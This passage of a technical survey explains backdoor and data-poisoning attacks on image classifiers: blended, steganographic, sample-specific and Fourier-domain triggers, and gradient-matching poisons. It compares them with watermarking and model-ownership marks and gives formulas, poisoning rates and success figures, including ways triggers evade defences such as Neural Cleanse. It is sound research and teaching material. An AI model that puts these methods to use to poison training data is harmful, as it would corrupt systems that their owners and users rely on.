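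Removing a watermark can also leave detectable traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, trained detectors to recognise the output of six removal methods. With a target of 1% false alarms, the detectors caught at least 99% of the processed images. In a stricter test of five methods, only one of 750 images had lost its mark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection. However, each detector was trained on examples from the method it was meant to detect, and might not recognise the output of a new one.

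### Deliberate attacks and ordinary processing

An owner has to expect opponents like the competition teams, who want to remove the mark and can keep trying. Everyday handling is much easier to survive. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that determined attackers can weaken invisible marks, but that the marks persist through standard editorial workflows. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) distinguishes ordinary wear from deliberate attack, and presents its watermark tests with compression, resizing, cropping and filtering as a measure of ordinary wear only.

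A backdoor trigger usually has to survive only routine image processing, not deliberate removal, because the victim does not know it exists. This processing can include JPEG compression, resizing to the network's input size, and the random crops and flips common in training. Occasional failures also matter less for a trigger than for a watermark. A trigger that works on nine images out of ten is still dangerous, while an owner whose watermark fails on one image in ten loses control of those images. A frequency pattern that regeneration would remove can therefore still be a reliable trigger, unless the victim cleans every incoming image as a precaution.

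## Hiding a trigger before Fourier methods

Anyone who looks through a training set poisoned with the BadNets method can notice a patch on some pictures and labels that do not match what those pictures show. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the work that followed as a search for patterns people cannot see and for attacks that need fewer poisoned images. Other researchers kept the labels correct. In *Deep Learning Backdoors*, Li and colleagues judged that no attack had yet perfectly combined an invisible trigger with correct labels.

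### Blending a faint pattern over the picture

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, replaced the patch with a faint pattern covering the whole image. They mixed the pattern $k$ with the picture $x$:

$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

Each pixel moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the pattern. A pixel changes by at most about 5 grey levels at $\alpha=0.02$, and by at most 51 at $\alpha=0.2$.

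They attacked a face-recognition network trained on a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The poisoned images were faces of other people, blended with the pattern and labelled as the target person. One pattern was a Hello Kitty cartoon and the other was random noise. With 115 poisoned images, the results included:

| Pattern | $\alpha$ in training | $\alpha$ at test time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
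| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 54% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in these tests, close to the 97.8% that a network without the backdoor reached. At $\alpha=0.2$ the cartoon was clearly visible in a picture, but the noise was still hard to notice.

The attacker can use a weak pattern in the training images, which someone may inspect, and a stronger one at test time. This makes the attack much more reliable, but the best result in the table is at $\alpha=0.5$, where the trigger is not hidden because half of the test picture is noise.

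The 115 poisoned images are only 0.02% of the dataset, but they would make up roughly a fifth of the images labeled with the target's name, since the average person in the dataset has about 470 images. Training also drew the same number of images for each person, so people with more pictures did not reduce the target's share.

Chen and colleagues also tried a version of the attack with sunglasses. They blended the glasses faintly into the training faces, at $\alpha=0.2$, and added them at full strength at test time. With one purple pair, 57 poisoned images gave an ASR above 90%. With a large black-framed pair, the same number of images gave only 7%, possibly because that pair changed less of the face.

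### Hiding text in the lowest bits

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that hides a text in the least significant bits of an image's colour values, a technique much older than backdoor attacks. Each colour value is stored as eight bits, and changing the last one alters the value by only one level, for example from 142 (10001110) to 143 (10001111). The attack overwrites these last bits with the bits of the text. If the text is too long to fit, it continues in the second-lowest bits.

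Their usual text was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, or 4,000 bits. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pictures, has 3,072 values, so the text fills the lowest bit of every value and the second-lowest bit of about 30% of them. If the original bits are random, the PSNR is about 48 dB, which is a smaller change than most watermarks make.

A network can learn such a faint trigger because the text puts the same bits in the same places every time, while the lowest bits of ordinary photographs look like noise. Thousands of tiny differences add up, much as they do in a correlation detector. Longer texts were easier to learn. Training took 300 passes through the data with a text of 200 characters and 11 passes with a text of 600.

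In these tests the trigger had to work on only one source class. On CIFAR-10, ASR reached 96.6% when the attacker poisoned 4% of that class. On traffic signs, the attacker had to poison 22% to reach 95.1%. When Li and colleagues changed the labels of traffic signs without hiding anything in the images, ASR was at most 2%, which confirmed that the networks were responding to the hidden text. The LPIPS distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.00014, compared with 0.0238 for a small BadNets pattern.

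The drawback is that these triggers are fragile. Data in the lowest bits does not survive compression, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain against Deep Neural Networks*, whose own trigger uses the DFT. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) says more generally that invisible triggers resemble added noise, so noise reduction may defeat them.

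### Shrinking the trigger with a norm penalty

Li and colleagues also let an optimiser design the trigger. It starts from random noise $r_0$ and looks for a pattern $r$ that strongly activates a chosen neuron while staying small:

$$\min_r\ \theta\,\lVert A(r)-c\,A(r_0)\rVert_2+\lambda\,\lVert r\rVert_p$$

Here $A(r)$ is the neuron's activation and $c$ is usually 10, so the first term pushes the activation towards ten times its starting value. The neuron is in the layer just before the output, and the attacker picks the one with the largest weight for the target label. The second term penalises the size of the pattern. It limits the pattern's overall energy when $p=2$, the number of values that change when $p=0$, and the largest single change when $p=\infty$.

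The two terms conflict, so the optimiser first raises the activation and then shrinks the pattern. The weights $\theta$ and $\lambda$ set the relative importance of the two terms. The attacker adds the finished pattern to some training images, changes their labels and retrains the network.

With the energy penalty, ASR on CIFAR-10 was above 90% at every strength tested. One of these triggers had an LPIPS distance of 0.0156, less than half that of an earlier optimised trigger without a penalty, but more than 100 times that of the hidden text. The advantage of the optimised trigger is that it exploits a neuron that already favours the target label, so the network needs little retraining.

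A faint pattern can still be easy to detect by other means. The defence Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small pattern that can turn any image into one particular class. It flagged the true target class under all three penalties, but failed when the trigger worked on only one source class and when Li and colleagues gave every class its own trigger.

### A different pattern for each picture

Many defences look for something that all triggered images have in common. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, avoided this by using a neural network to generate a different pattern for each image. They based the network on *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), which was built to hide web links in photographs and can recover 56 bits from a photograph of a printed picture. Its designers call it steganography, but it works as a robust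 watermark, and *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) discusses it as one.

The system has an encoder and a decoder, trained together. The encoder takes a picture and a short text, such as the name of the target class, and returns a slightly altered picture. The decoder is trained to recover the text from it. Training rewards correct decoding and penalises visible changes, which are measured by pixel error, LPIPS and a third network that scores the result. The attacker then runs the encoder on some training images and gives them the target label. The victim's classifier is trained without the decoder and has to learn what the altered images have in common.

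On 200 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ASR was 99.5% at a 10% poisoning rate and above 95% at 2%. Clean accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.5%. An encoder trained on photographs of faces worked almost as well on the ImageNet pictures, so an attacker can reuse an existing encoder.

It is less clear that the trigger is invisible. Li and colleagues judged that the altered pictures looked natural, but the PSNR was only 27.2 dB, slightly lower than for the blurred StegaStamp photographs in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A high PSNR can also mislead. A small square at 10% opacity, which Li and colleagues used for comparison, scored 45.8 dB but was quite obvious against a dark background.

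They also tested whether each image needed its own pattern by giving every test image the noise that the encoder had made for a different one. ASR on ImageNet dropped to 23.3%, as expected. On a dataset of faces it was still 98.1%, perhaps because aligned faces are so similar that one pattern works on all of them. A defence that looks for a common pattern might therefore work better on faces than on varied photographs.

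More recently, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) also generates its triggers with a StegaStamp-style encoder.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

All the attacks above change labels, so a careful inspector could still find a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the labels correct and left the trigger out of the training images.

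Their attack targets victims who download a trained network and retrain only its last layer or layers. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the retrained part receives only these features as input. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have similar features.

Suppose the attacker wants the network to mistake dogs for cats whenever a coloured patch is present. The attacker pastes the patch on a dog picture to get $\tilde s$, takes an ordinary cat picture $t$, and searches for a poisoned image $z$:

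$$\min_z\ \lVert f(z)-f(\tilde s)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-t\rVert_\infty<\epsilon$$

The function $f$ gives an image's features. The constraint keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon=16$ levels, out of 255, of the cat picture. The result still looks like a cat and is correctly labeled "cat", but its features are close to those of a dog with the patch. Retraining on it trains the network to classify that region of feature space as "cat". A picture of a dog with the patch, given to the network later, has features in the same region.

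A single poisoned image would work only for one dog and one patch position, so Saha and colleagues optimised 100 at a time. At each step they drew new source pictures, pasted the patch at random places, and matched each patched picture to a poisoned image with similar features. They moved each poisoned image slightly towards its match, then adjusted any pixel that had changed by more than the limit allowed to bring it back within range.

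The main experiment used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones of the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. The retrained classifier was 98.2% accurate on clean images. Poisoning reduced accuracy on patched images of the source class from 98.7% to 43.7%. With only two classes, every misclassified source image was assigned to the target class, so the attack success rate (ASR) was 56.3%. With 400 poisoned images, the ASR rose to 78.6%, compared with 77.7% for a BadNets attack in the same setting, so hiding the trigger made little difference to the ASR.

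The attack was weaker on harder tasks. With 20 classes, it succeeded on 69.3% of patched images from one chosen class, but on only 30.7% when the images could come from any class. Retraining more layers also weakened it, because the features then differed from those the attacker had used.

### Two meanings of "hidden"

In the attack by Saha and colleagues, "hidden" means that the trigger is absent from the training data. At test time, it is a brightly coloured square that anyone can see. The blended patterns, hidden text and encoder noise appear in both the training and test images, but are meant to be too faint to notice. Frequency triggers are hidden in this second way too.

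The difference matters because different people inspect the training images and the finished system's inputs. The coloured square is not in the training images, so someone checking the dataset cannot find it, but someone watching the system's inputs can see it easily. Neither person is likely to notice a faint trigger by eye, but it is present in the training images, so a statistical test could detect it.

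Saha and colleagues chose a visible patch because, they argue, a trigger that is easy to apply matters more during an attack than one that is invisible. An attacker can hold a printed square in front of a camera, but normally needs access to the image file to add a faint pattern over the whole picture.

### Training from scratch

The feature-matching method depends on the attacker knowing which features the victim's network will use. If the victim trains a new network from scratch, the features will be different. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested the attack by Saha and colleagues in this setting, on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, and reported an average ASR of about 4%.

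Their own attack, Sleeper Agent, aims at the training process instead. A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction given by a gradient. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient that would teach the network to misclassify patched images, and $g_{\text{train}}$ the gradient that the poisoned images actually produce. The attacker alters the poisoned images, again by at most 16 levels per pixel value, to minimise

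$$1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Learning from the correctly labelled, patch-free images then has much the same effect as learning the backdoor directly.

The attacker has to compute the gradients on a substitute network, which changes as it learns. Souri and colleagues therefore retrained the substitute several times during the process. They also chose images with large gradients because these influence training more. Together, the two additions raised ASR on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 85%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, ASR was 44%.

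Success varied widely between pairs of classes and depended on how well the substitute matched the victim's network. Images optimised on one type of network averaged only 30% success on two others, although using several substitute networks raised the average to more than 50%. Tightening the limit from 16 levels to 8 cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 37%. As in the original attack, the trigger at test time was a visible patch.

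### A single wave as the trigger

Shortly before the feature-matching attack appeared, *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) combined correct labels with a faint pattern. Barni came from watermarking research and had worked with Bartolini and others on the statistical detectors for marks in Fourier magnitudes.

The attack adds a weak signal to some training images of the target class without changing their labels. At test time, the attacker adds the same signal to an image of any other class. Keeping the correct labels makes the attack harder, because the network can learn what the object looks like and ignore the signal, which it would have to learn if the labels were changed. But if too many images carry the signal, the network may rely on it so heavily that it fails on clean images.

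For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a ramp that slowly brightened the dark background from left to right. They found that a ramp was hard for the network to detect in busy pictures of traffic signs, so there they used a wave:

$$v(m,n)=\Delta\sin(2\pi fn/N)$$

The value depends only on the column $n$, so the wave appears as vertical stripes. In the main experiment the images were 32 × 32 pixels, with $\Delta=20$ and $f=6$. Although the researchers defined the wave in pixels, it is also about the simplest possible Fourier trigger. A sine is the difference of two complex exponentials:

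$$v(m,n)=\frac{\Delta}{2j}\left(e^{2\pi jfn/N}-e^{-2\pi jfn/N}\right)$$

Comparing this with the inverse DFT gives the coefficients directly:

$$V(0,f)=-\frac{j\,\Delta MN}{2},\qquad V(0,-f)=+\frac{j\,\Delta MN}{2}$$

The trigger's only nonzero coefficients are the conjugate pair at $(0,6)$ and $(0,-6)$, each with a magnitude of 20 × 1,024 / 2 = 10,240. Because the DFT is linear, adding the wave to a picture adds these two numbers to the picture's own coefficients, apart from any effect of clipping. This can change both magnitude and phase, whereas the watermarking procedure in the 512 × 512 example changes only magnitude.

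The wave is also 200 times as high as each wave in that watermark. Adding it gives a mean squared error of 200, or a PSNR of about 25 dB. Barni and colleagues describe it as almost, but not perfectly, invisible. A watermark detector has the key, but here the network had to learn the wave from about 200 images, which were 20% of the target class and a little over 1% of the training set.

Accuracy on clean signs stayed above 95% for every class. The attack success rate (ASR) depended on the target sign and the strength of the wave at test time. For one speed-limit sign, it rose from 39% at the weakest setting to 87% at the strongest, and for a danger sign, from 26% to 78%. These figures make the attack look more effective than it was, because they are averages over only the seven classes that were easiest to fool. The stronger waves would also be easier to see.

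Another test used two triggers in the same network, with $f=6$ for one target sign and $f=3$ for another. With waves 60 levels high at test time, the triggers succeeded on 90% and 67% of images, respectively, again averaged over the best seven results. In Fourier terms, the network had learned to associate each of two pairs of coefficients with a different label.

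## Turning a Fourier watermark into a trigger

Within a few years of the striped wave of Barni and colleagues, other researchers were deliberately building triggers with watermarking methods. Most parts of a watermarking system have a counterpart in a backdoor attack:

| Watermarking | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|
| Marked image | Poisoned training image, and later the triggered input |
| Keyed pattern | Trigger |
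| Detector | Trained network |
| Message | Target output |
| False alarm | Clean image that gets the target output |
| Missed mark | Triggered image that does not get it |

Quiring, Arp and Rieck had already worked out part of this correspondence in *Fraternal Twins* (2017). They treated watermark detection as a special case of classification with two classes, "marked" and "unmarked". Someone who alters a marked picture until the detector stops responding faces the same problem as someone who alters a picture until a classifier mislabels it, so a defence from one field can work in the other. They covered two kinds of attack on machine learning, evading a model and copying it, because both had concrete counterparts in watermarking. They left out poisoning. A conventional watermark detector does not learn from data, so an attacker has no training set to poison.

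### A detector that has to be learned

The designer of a watermark writes the detector and gives it the key, but a backdoor attacker supplies only examples, from which the network has to learn which pattern matters. It can do this because the same trigger appears with the same label in thousands of training pictures. Such repetition is also why reusing a watermark is risky. In the 512 × 512 example, averaging the spectra of a hundred pictures exposes a mark they share.

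A watermark owner is safer using a different key for each picture, but a trigger has to follow the same rule in all the poisoned pictures. Even the sample-specific triggers of Li, Li and colleagues come from a single encoder.

A learned detector also doesn't inherit the robustness of the original one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, used finished watermarking systems to make triggers for InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They trained it to return a fixed picture whenever the input carried the watermark. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the ASR for two of the watermarks was as follows:

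| Change to the marked input | StegaStamp | RoSteALS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Added noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

StegaStamp's own decoder still works after a picture is printed and photographed, but the editing model had to learn its own way of recognising the mark, which almost never worked on rotated pictures. A third watermark, VINE, changed the pictures least, with a PSNR of 37.9 dB against 31.9 dB for StegaStamp, but its ASR was only 55.2%. Chen, Huang and colleagues explain this by how far each watermark moves the picture in the model's compressed representation, with StegaStamp moving it furthest.

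A trigger made from a watermark can keep some of the watermark's robustness. *Bloodroot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 1% of a set of spoken commands with marks from AudioSeal, an existing audio watermark, made five times stronger. A filter that weakened everything above 3,800 hertz cut the ASR from 95% to 45%, while the ASR of three earlier audio triggers fell to between 1% and 10%. Fine-tuning the watermark generator for the attack raised the ASR after filtering to 53%.

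### One bit and more false alarms

An image watermark often carries 60 to 100 bits. A trigger needs only one bit, to show whether it is present. An attacker with several triggers needs slightly more. Barni and colleagues put two waves in one network, which allows three possibilities (one wave, the other, or neither) and so takes about 1.6 bits.

An attacker can also tolerate many more false alarms than a watermark owner. The mark in the 512 × 512 example scores 20.7 standard deviations, and a threshold of 5 limits false alarms to 1 in 3.5 million. If a network learned an equally good detector with a threshold of 2, it would respond to 2.3% of clean pictures, and a trigger that scored only 4 would work 97.7% of the time. The attacker could then make the mark about five times fainter, which would raise the PSNR from 41 to 55 dB. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, the average magnitude at each marked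 coefficient would still be four standard errors from its normal value, which is enough evidence to learn the pattern.

This calculation is optimistic because training may not find the best detector. The trigger also has to outweigh the rest of the picture in the network's classification, whereas a watermark detector does not have to classify the picture.

The false alarms would lower clean accuracy, because the network misclassifies any clean picture that sets off the backdoor and belongs to a class other than the attacker's target. With 2.3% false alarms, the drop would be at most 2.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy can also fall for other reasons, and most studies do not separate the causes. Chen, Huang and colleagues measured false alarms directly, as the share of unmarked inputs for which the editing model returned the attacker's picture. The rate was zero for StegaStamp, 0.3% for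 RoSteALS and 11.4% for VINE. JPEG compression raised StegaStamp's rate to 8.3%.

The backdoored network needs no key when it runs, because its weights contain whatever it has learned about the trigger. The victim runs the detector without knowing it, and the attacker needs the pattern only to mark inputs. But as with a public watermarking scheme, other people may hold the software that contains the secret, and someone with the weights can try to reconstruct the pattern.

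### Backdoors as proof of ownership

Model owners combined watermarks and backdoors before attackers did. A company that sells a trained network may later suspect that a rival's online service runs a copy. The company can send images to the service and see the labels it returns, but cannot inspect the weights. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed training the network before the sale to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of images. If the rival's service gives the same wrong labels, it is probably running a copy.

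They define a backdoor as a set of images $T$ together with a function $T_L$ that gives each image its wrong label. If $f(x)$ is the correct label of an image, the marked network $\hat M$ has to satisfy two conditions for some small $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr_{x\notin T}\bigl[\hat M(x)\ne f(x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon,\qquad \Pr_{x\in T}\bigl[\hat M(x)\ne T_L(x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

The first condition is high clean accuracy and the second is a high attack success rate, so an owner and an attacker want the same behaviour from the network.

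An owner also has to convince other people, but anyone can search a network for pictures it gets wrong and present them as a secret set. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the set hidden until the owner reveals it and ensures that the owner cannot change it in the meantime. The backdoor is the key for marking the network, and the commitment is the key for verifying the mark. Adi and colleagues also require that a thief who knows the method cannot remove the mark, and that nobody can prepare a key in advance that fits networks they have never seen.

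The evidence is statistical, as with the bits of an image watermark. Suppose the owner chose random labels from ten classes for 20 images, and an unrelated network matches each label with a probability of 1 in 10. The chance of at least 15 matches is then about 1 in 100 billion. This assumes the matches are independent, which may not be true if all the images share one pattern and one label, because a network that happened to respond to that pattern with that label would match on most of them.

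Adi and colleagues used abstract pictures as their secret images. In *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (2019), Li, Hu and colleagues point out that a thief could train a filter to recognise such unusual queries and answer them at random. A forger who sees a visible mark can also copy it. Li, Hu and colleagues tested an earlier kind of ownership mark, the visible word "TEST". When they put it on new pictures, the marked network gave the owner's labels more than 91% of the time.

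They therefore hid the owner's logo in ordinary pictures. They call the result a blind watermark, by which they mean that people cannot see it, not that a detector can work without the cover image. They embed the logo with a neural network instead of the Fourier transform. The network takes a picture and the logo and produces a nearly identical picture. They train it alongside a second network, which is trained to tell the two versions apart, and the classifier that the owner wants to protect. They marked 1% of the training pictures and gave each one a random label.

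The tests covered 15 classifiers, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Marked classifiers gave the owner's labels for more than 90% of the pictures with a hidden logo, while unmarked ones matched on 9% to 13%, about the same as guessing. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A simple filter could not tell the marked pictures from ordinary ones, and a stronger filter, built on a trained ResNet-18 network, reached an AUC of 0.65, only a little better than guessing. Both filters recognised the earlier kinds of secret image, with AUCs of at least 0.94. The mark also survived further training, with the share of correct answers falling by at most 9.5 percentage points after 100 more passes through new data.

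### Ownership triggers in the frequency domain

In *Protecting the intellectual property of deep neural networks with watermarking* (2020), Li, Zhong and colleagues created ownership triggers by watermarking pictures in the frequency domain, because such marks are hard to see and survive signal processing. In tests on three datasets and eight networks, networks marked with these triggers worked about as well as those marked by earlier methods and were harder for other people to claim as their own.

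Liu, Wu and Zhang (2022), in *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis*, used the DFT to add the same set of waves to every picture in the secret set, with a secret key controlling the strength of each wave. They argued for the lower-middle frequencies for the same reasons as watermark designers. With 500 training pictures marked, a ResNet-18 network recognised 99% of new marked pictures on each of three datasets. The PSNR was between 36 and 39 dB.

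An owner has one option that is of little use to most attackers. Liu, Wu and Zhang gave the marked pictures a label of their own, such as an eleventh class in a ten-class problem. An attacker usually wants the network to confuse two real classes, for example to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The difference affects clean accuracy:

| Dataset and network | No mark | New label | Existing label |
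|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.96% | 93.88% | 92.94% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 67.38% | 67.34% | 64.12% |

The pictures and waves were the same in both versions, so the extra loss comes from the choice of label. Using an existing label forces the network to give that label to pictures that look like other classes. The small losses reported for ownership marks therefore may not apply to attacks.

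Their compression tests also show how much a learned detector depends on its training. At JPEG quality 60, the ResNet-18 network recognised only 29% of marked CIFAR-10 pictures, but adding compressed pictures to the training set raised this to 76%. At quality 40, the same addition raised the rate only from 3% to 6%.

Horizontal flipping made no difference, which Liu, Wu and Zhang attribute to the symmetry of the trigger in the spectrum. The symmetry of a real image's spectrum links $(u,v)$ with $(-u,-v)$, but a horizontal flip moves a wave from $(u,v)$ to $(u,-v)$, so that symmetry cannot explain the result. Accuracy on ordinary traffic signs also stayed at exactly 97.28% for one network, even though flipping turns a "keep left" sign into "keep right". The flipping result therefore needs independent confirmation.

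Other owners want a mark that breaks easily. Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, train a model to produce a specific image when it receives a trigger. If someone later modifies the model, this response should disappear, so the owner can detect the change. They credit Adi and colleagues with introducing backdoors as watermarks.

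### From ownership to attack

An attacker can use the same technique by choosing a harmful label and keeping the trigger secret from the model's owner. *BlindNet backdoor* (Kwon and Kim, 2022) explicitly presents a blind watermark as an attack. The method uses a Fourier transform to insert a particular image into one frequency band of each poisoned picture. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.3% and clean accuracy was 88.9%.

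*A stealthy and robust backdoor attack via frequency domain transform* (Hou, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also starts from digital watermarking, and cites the spread-spectrum scheme of Cox's group and the phase watermark of O'Ruanaidh and colleagues. It presents one trigger designed with the DFT and another with the DCT. Both methods divide the picture into blocks and put the trigger in each block, so that some copies can survive if part of the picture is lost.

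On traffic signs, the reported improvements over BadNets and blended triggers were at least 81% under random horizontal flips and 68% under vertical flips. Under random crops, they were at least 25% with 2 pixels of padding and 63% with 4. BadNets is a weak comparison for flips because its trigger is a corner patch, which a flip moves to a different corner.

### The DFT trigger of Liu and colleagues

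Liu and colleagues say they modeled their attack on the DFT blind watermark. The attacker runs a training service and so controls both the data and the training, as in one of Gu and colleagues' scenarios.

The attacker chooses a pattern $T$ in the spectrum and a strength $\alpha$, and changes the DFT of each selected picture to

$$F'(u,v)=F(u,v)+\alpha\,T(u,v)$$

The program then applies the inverse DFT, brings the pixel values back into the range 0 to 1, and changes the label to the target class. Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures this way and retrained an existing network on the poisoned and clean pictures together, with a small learning rate. At test time, they added the same pattern at the same strength.

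Since the inverse DFT is linear, the equation has a simple equivalent in pixels. If $t$ is the inverse DFT of $T$, then

$$f'(m,n)=f(m,n)+\alpha\,t(m,n)$$

Every poisoned picture therefore receives the same pattern of pixels, apart from the final adjustment of the range. This makes the trigger more like the blended random noise of Chen, Liu and colleagues than like a watermark in the magnitudes, whose pixel pattern changes with the phases of the cover image. A fixed pattern is easier to learn, but it is also easier to copy, because anyone with a poisoned picture and its original can add the difference between them to any other picture.

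The published procedure does not mention copying the change to the mirror coefficient. If $T$ lacks conjugate symmetry, part of it does not reach the pixels, as with Tree-Ring's key. A network learns the part that does, so the omission would only make the trigger fainter.

On MNIST, the target was the digit 5:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Passes through the training data | ASR | Clean accuracy | Distance from original |
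|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 98.48% | 98.53% | 0.0122 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 99.99% | 98.31% | 0.0610 |
| 1 | 3 | 99.99% | 98.89% | 0.1219 |

Reducing the strength to a tenth hardly affected the final attack success rate, but the network needed 16 times as much training. A fainter mark immediately lowers the score from a fixed watermark detector, whereas a network can make up for some of the lost strength by training for longer.

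The distances are proportional to $\alpha$, as the pixel equation predicts, and are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over 28 × 28 pixels, the distance at $\alpha=0.1$ corresponds to about 0.11 grey levels per pixel. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so a pixel value of 142.11 is saved as 142. The watermark in the 512 × 512 example survives rounding because its waves together change a typical pixel by 2.2 levels. The procedure of Liu and colleagues has no rounding step, so their faintest trigger might vanish when an attacker saves it in an ordinary file. At $\alpha=1$, the change is about 1.1 levels, and much of it should survive.

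For colour pictures, they tried two versions. Trigger A adds a separate pattern to the spectrum of each colour channel. Trigger B converts the picture to greyscale, adds a single pattern to its spectrum and converts the result back to colour. On CIFAR-10, with "deer" as the target, the ASR was above 90% at $\alpha=0.3$. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they looked for the lowest strength that kept both ASR and clean accuracy high, and compared the results with a conventional visible trigger:

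| Trigger | $\alpha$ | ASR | Clean accuracy | Distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, colour | 0.5 | 90.14% | 95.26% | 1.057 | 0.0019 |
| B, greyscale | 1 | 89.11% | 95.06% | 0.914 | 0.00078 |
| Visible trigger | – | – | – | 36.40 | 0.049 |

Trigger B changed the pictures slightly less than Trigger A and had less than half its LPIPS score, but its ASR was about one percentage point lower. Both were far less visible than the conventional trigger. The ASR was lower than on MNIST, perhaps because a faint pattern is harder to pick out in busy photographs than in plain digits on a black background. The ASR is slightly inflated because the test included pictures from the target class. Leaving those out would lower an ASR of 90% by about one point.

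### How much the results support

In a paper published in 2023, Liu and colleagues say that, as far as they know, theirs is the first backdoor method in the frequency domain, but Kwon and Kim had already published an attack based on the same idea. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) and *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) are earlier still, and *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) describes another existing attack, FIBA, which mixes the low frequencies of two images. The newest works that Liu and colleagues cite date from 2020, so they may have done the research before these attacks appeared. But Barni and colleagues had used a single wave as a trigger even earlier, in 2019.

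Liu and colleagues also say that their method changes pictures less than the hidden trigger backdoor attack of Saha and colleagues. They show example pictures from that attack, but their comparison table has figures only for their own triggers and the conventional one. The claim is plausible, since Saha and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 levels. But that larger change let them keep the labels correct and leave the trigger out of the training data, whereas the DFT attack changes the labels and puts the trigger in every poisoned picture.

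They did not test the trigger against any defence or report how well it worked after compression, cropping or rotation, although they mention robustness to image processing as an advantage of DFT watermarks. The similar trigger of Liu, Wu and Zhang mostly failed when pictures were compressed at JPEG quality 60, unless the training set also contained compressed pictures.

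## Triggers made by mixing the magnitudes of two images

The DFT trigger of Liu, Wang and colleagues adds the same pattern of pixels to every picture. FIBA and its successors instead take the trigger from a second photograph, which is the same for every poisoned picture. The attacker keeps all the phases of the original picture but moves some of its Fourier magnitudes part of the way towards those of the second photograph. The method depends on people recognising a picture mainly by its phase, while a network can also learn to respond to magnitude.

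### What the phase preserves

Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, swapped the phases of two photographs. As in the boat and mandrill example, each resulting picture resembled the photograph that supplied its phases. They trace the observation to X-ray crystallography. In tests reported in 1961, a map of a crystal made from the correct phases and the magnitudes of an unrelated structure still showed the atoms in roughly the right places.

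Their explanation is that phase records where lines and points lie. Changing the magnitudes while keeping the phases multiplies each coefficient by a positive number, which engineers call zero-phase filtering. Such a filter tends to turn a bright point into a small pattern centred on the same point. Edges may soften or sharpen but stay in place.

However, a change that keeps the phase can still be visible. In *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) blurred a photograph with a zero-phase filter, which made it look clearly different but left the phases intact. They then discarded the blurred magnitudes and rebuilt the picture from its phases. They suggest that the average magnitudes of many photographs would probably work better for this than setting every magnitude to the same value. Photographs have broadly similar magnitudes, so the magnitudes of one can partly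 replace those of another.

### The mixing formula

Mixing magnitudes was first used for a harmless purpose, to train a network on street scenes from a video game so that it could be used on photographs of real streets. *FDA* (Yang and Soatto, 2020) replaced the low-frequency magnitudes of each game image with those of a real photograph and kept the game image's phases. The game image took on some of the photograph's colour and lighting, but the cars and pedestrians stayed in their labelled positions. Replacing a larger range of frequencies made the images more alike but produced visible artefacts.

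The backdoor attacks mix the magnitudes instead of replacing them. Let $F$ be the DFT of the picture to be poisoned and $T$ the DFT of the second image, called the trigger image. The new magnitude is

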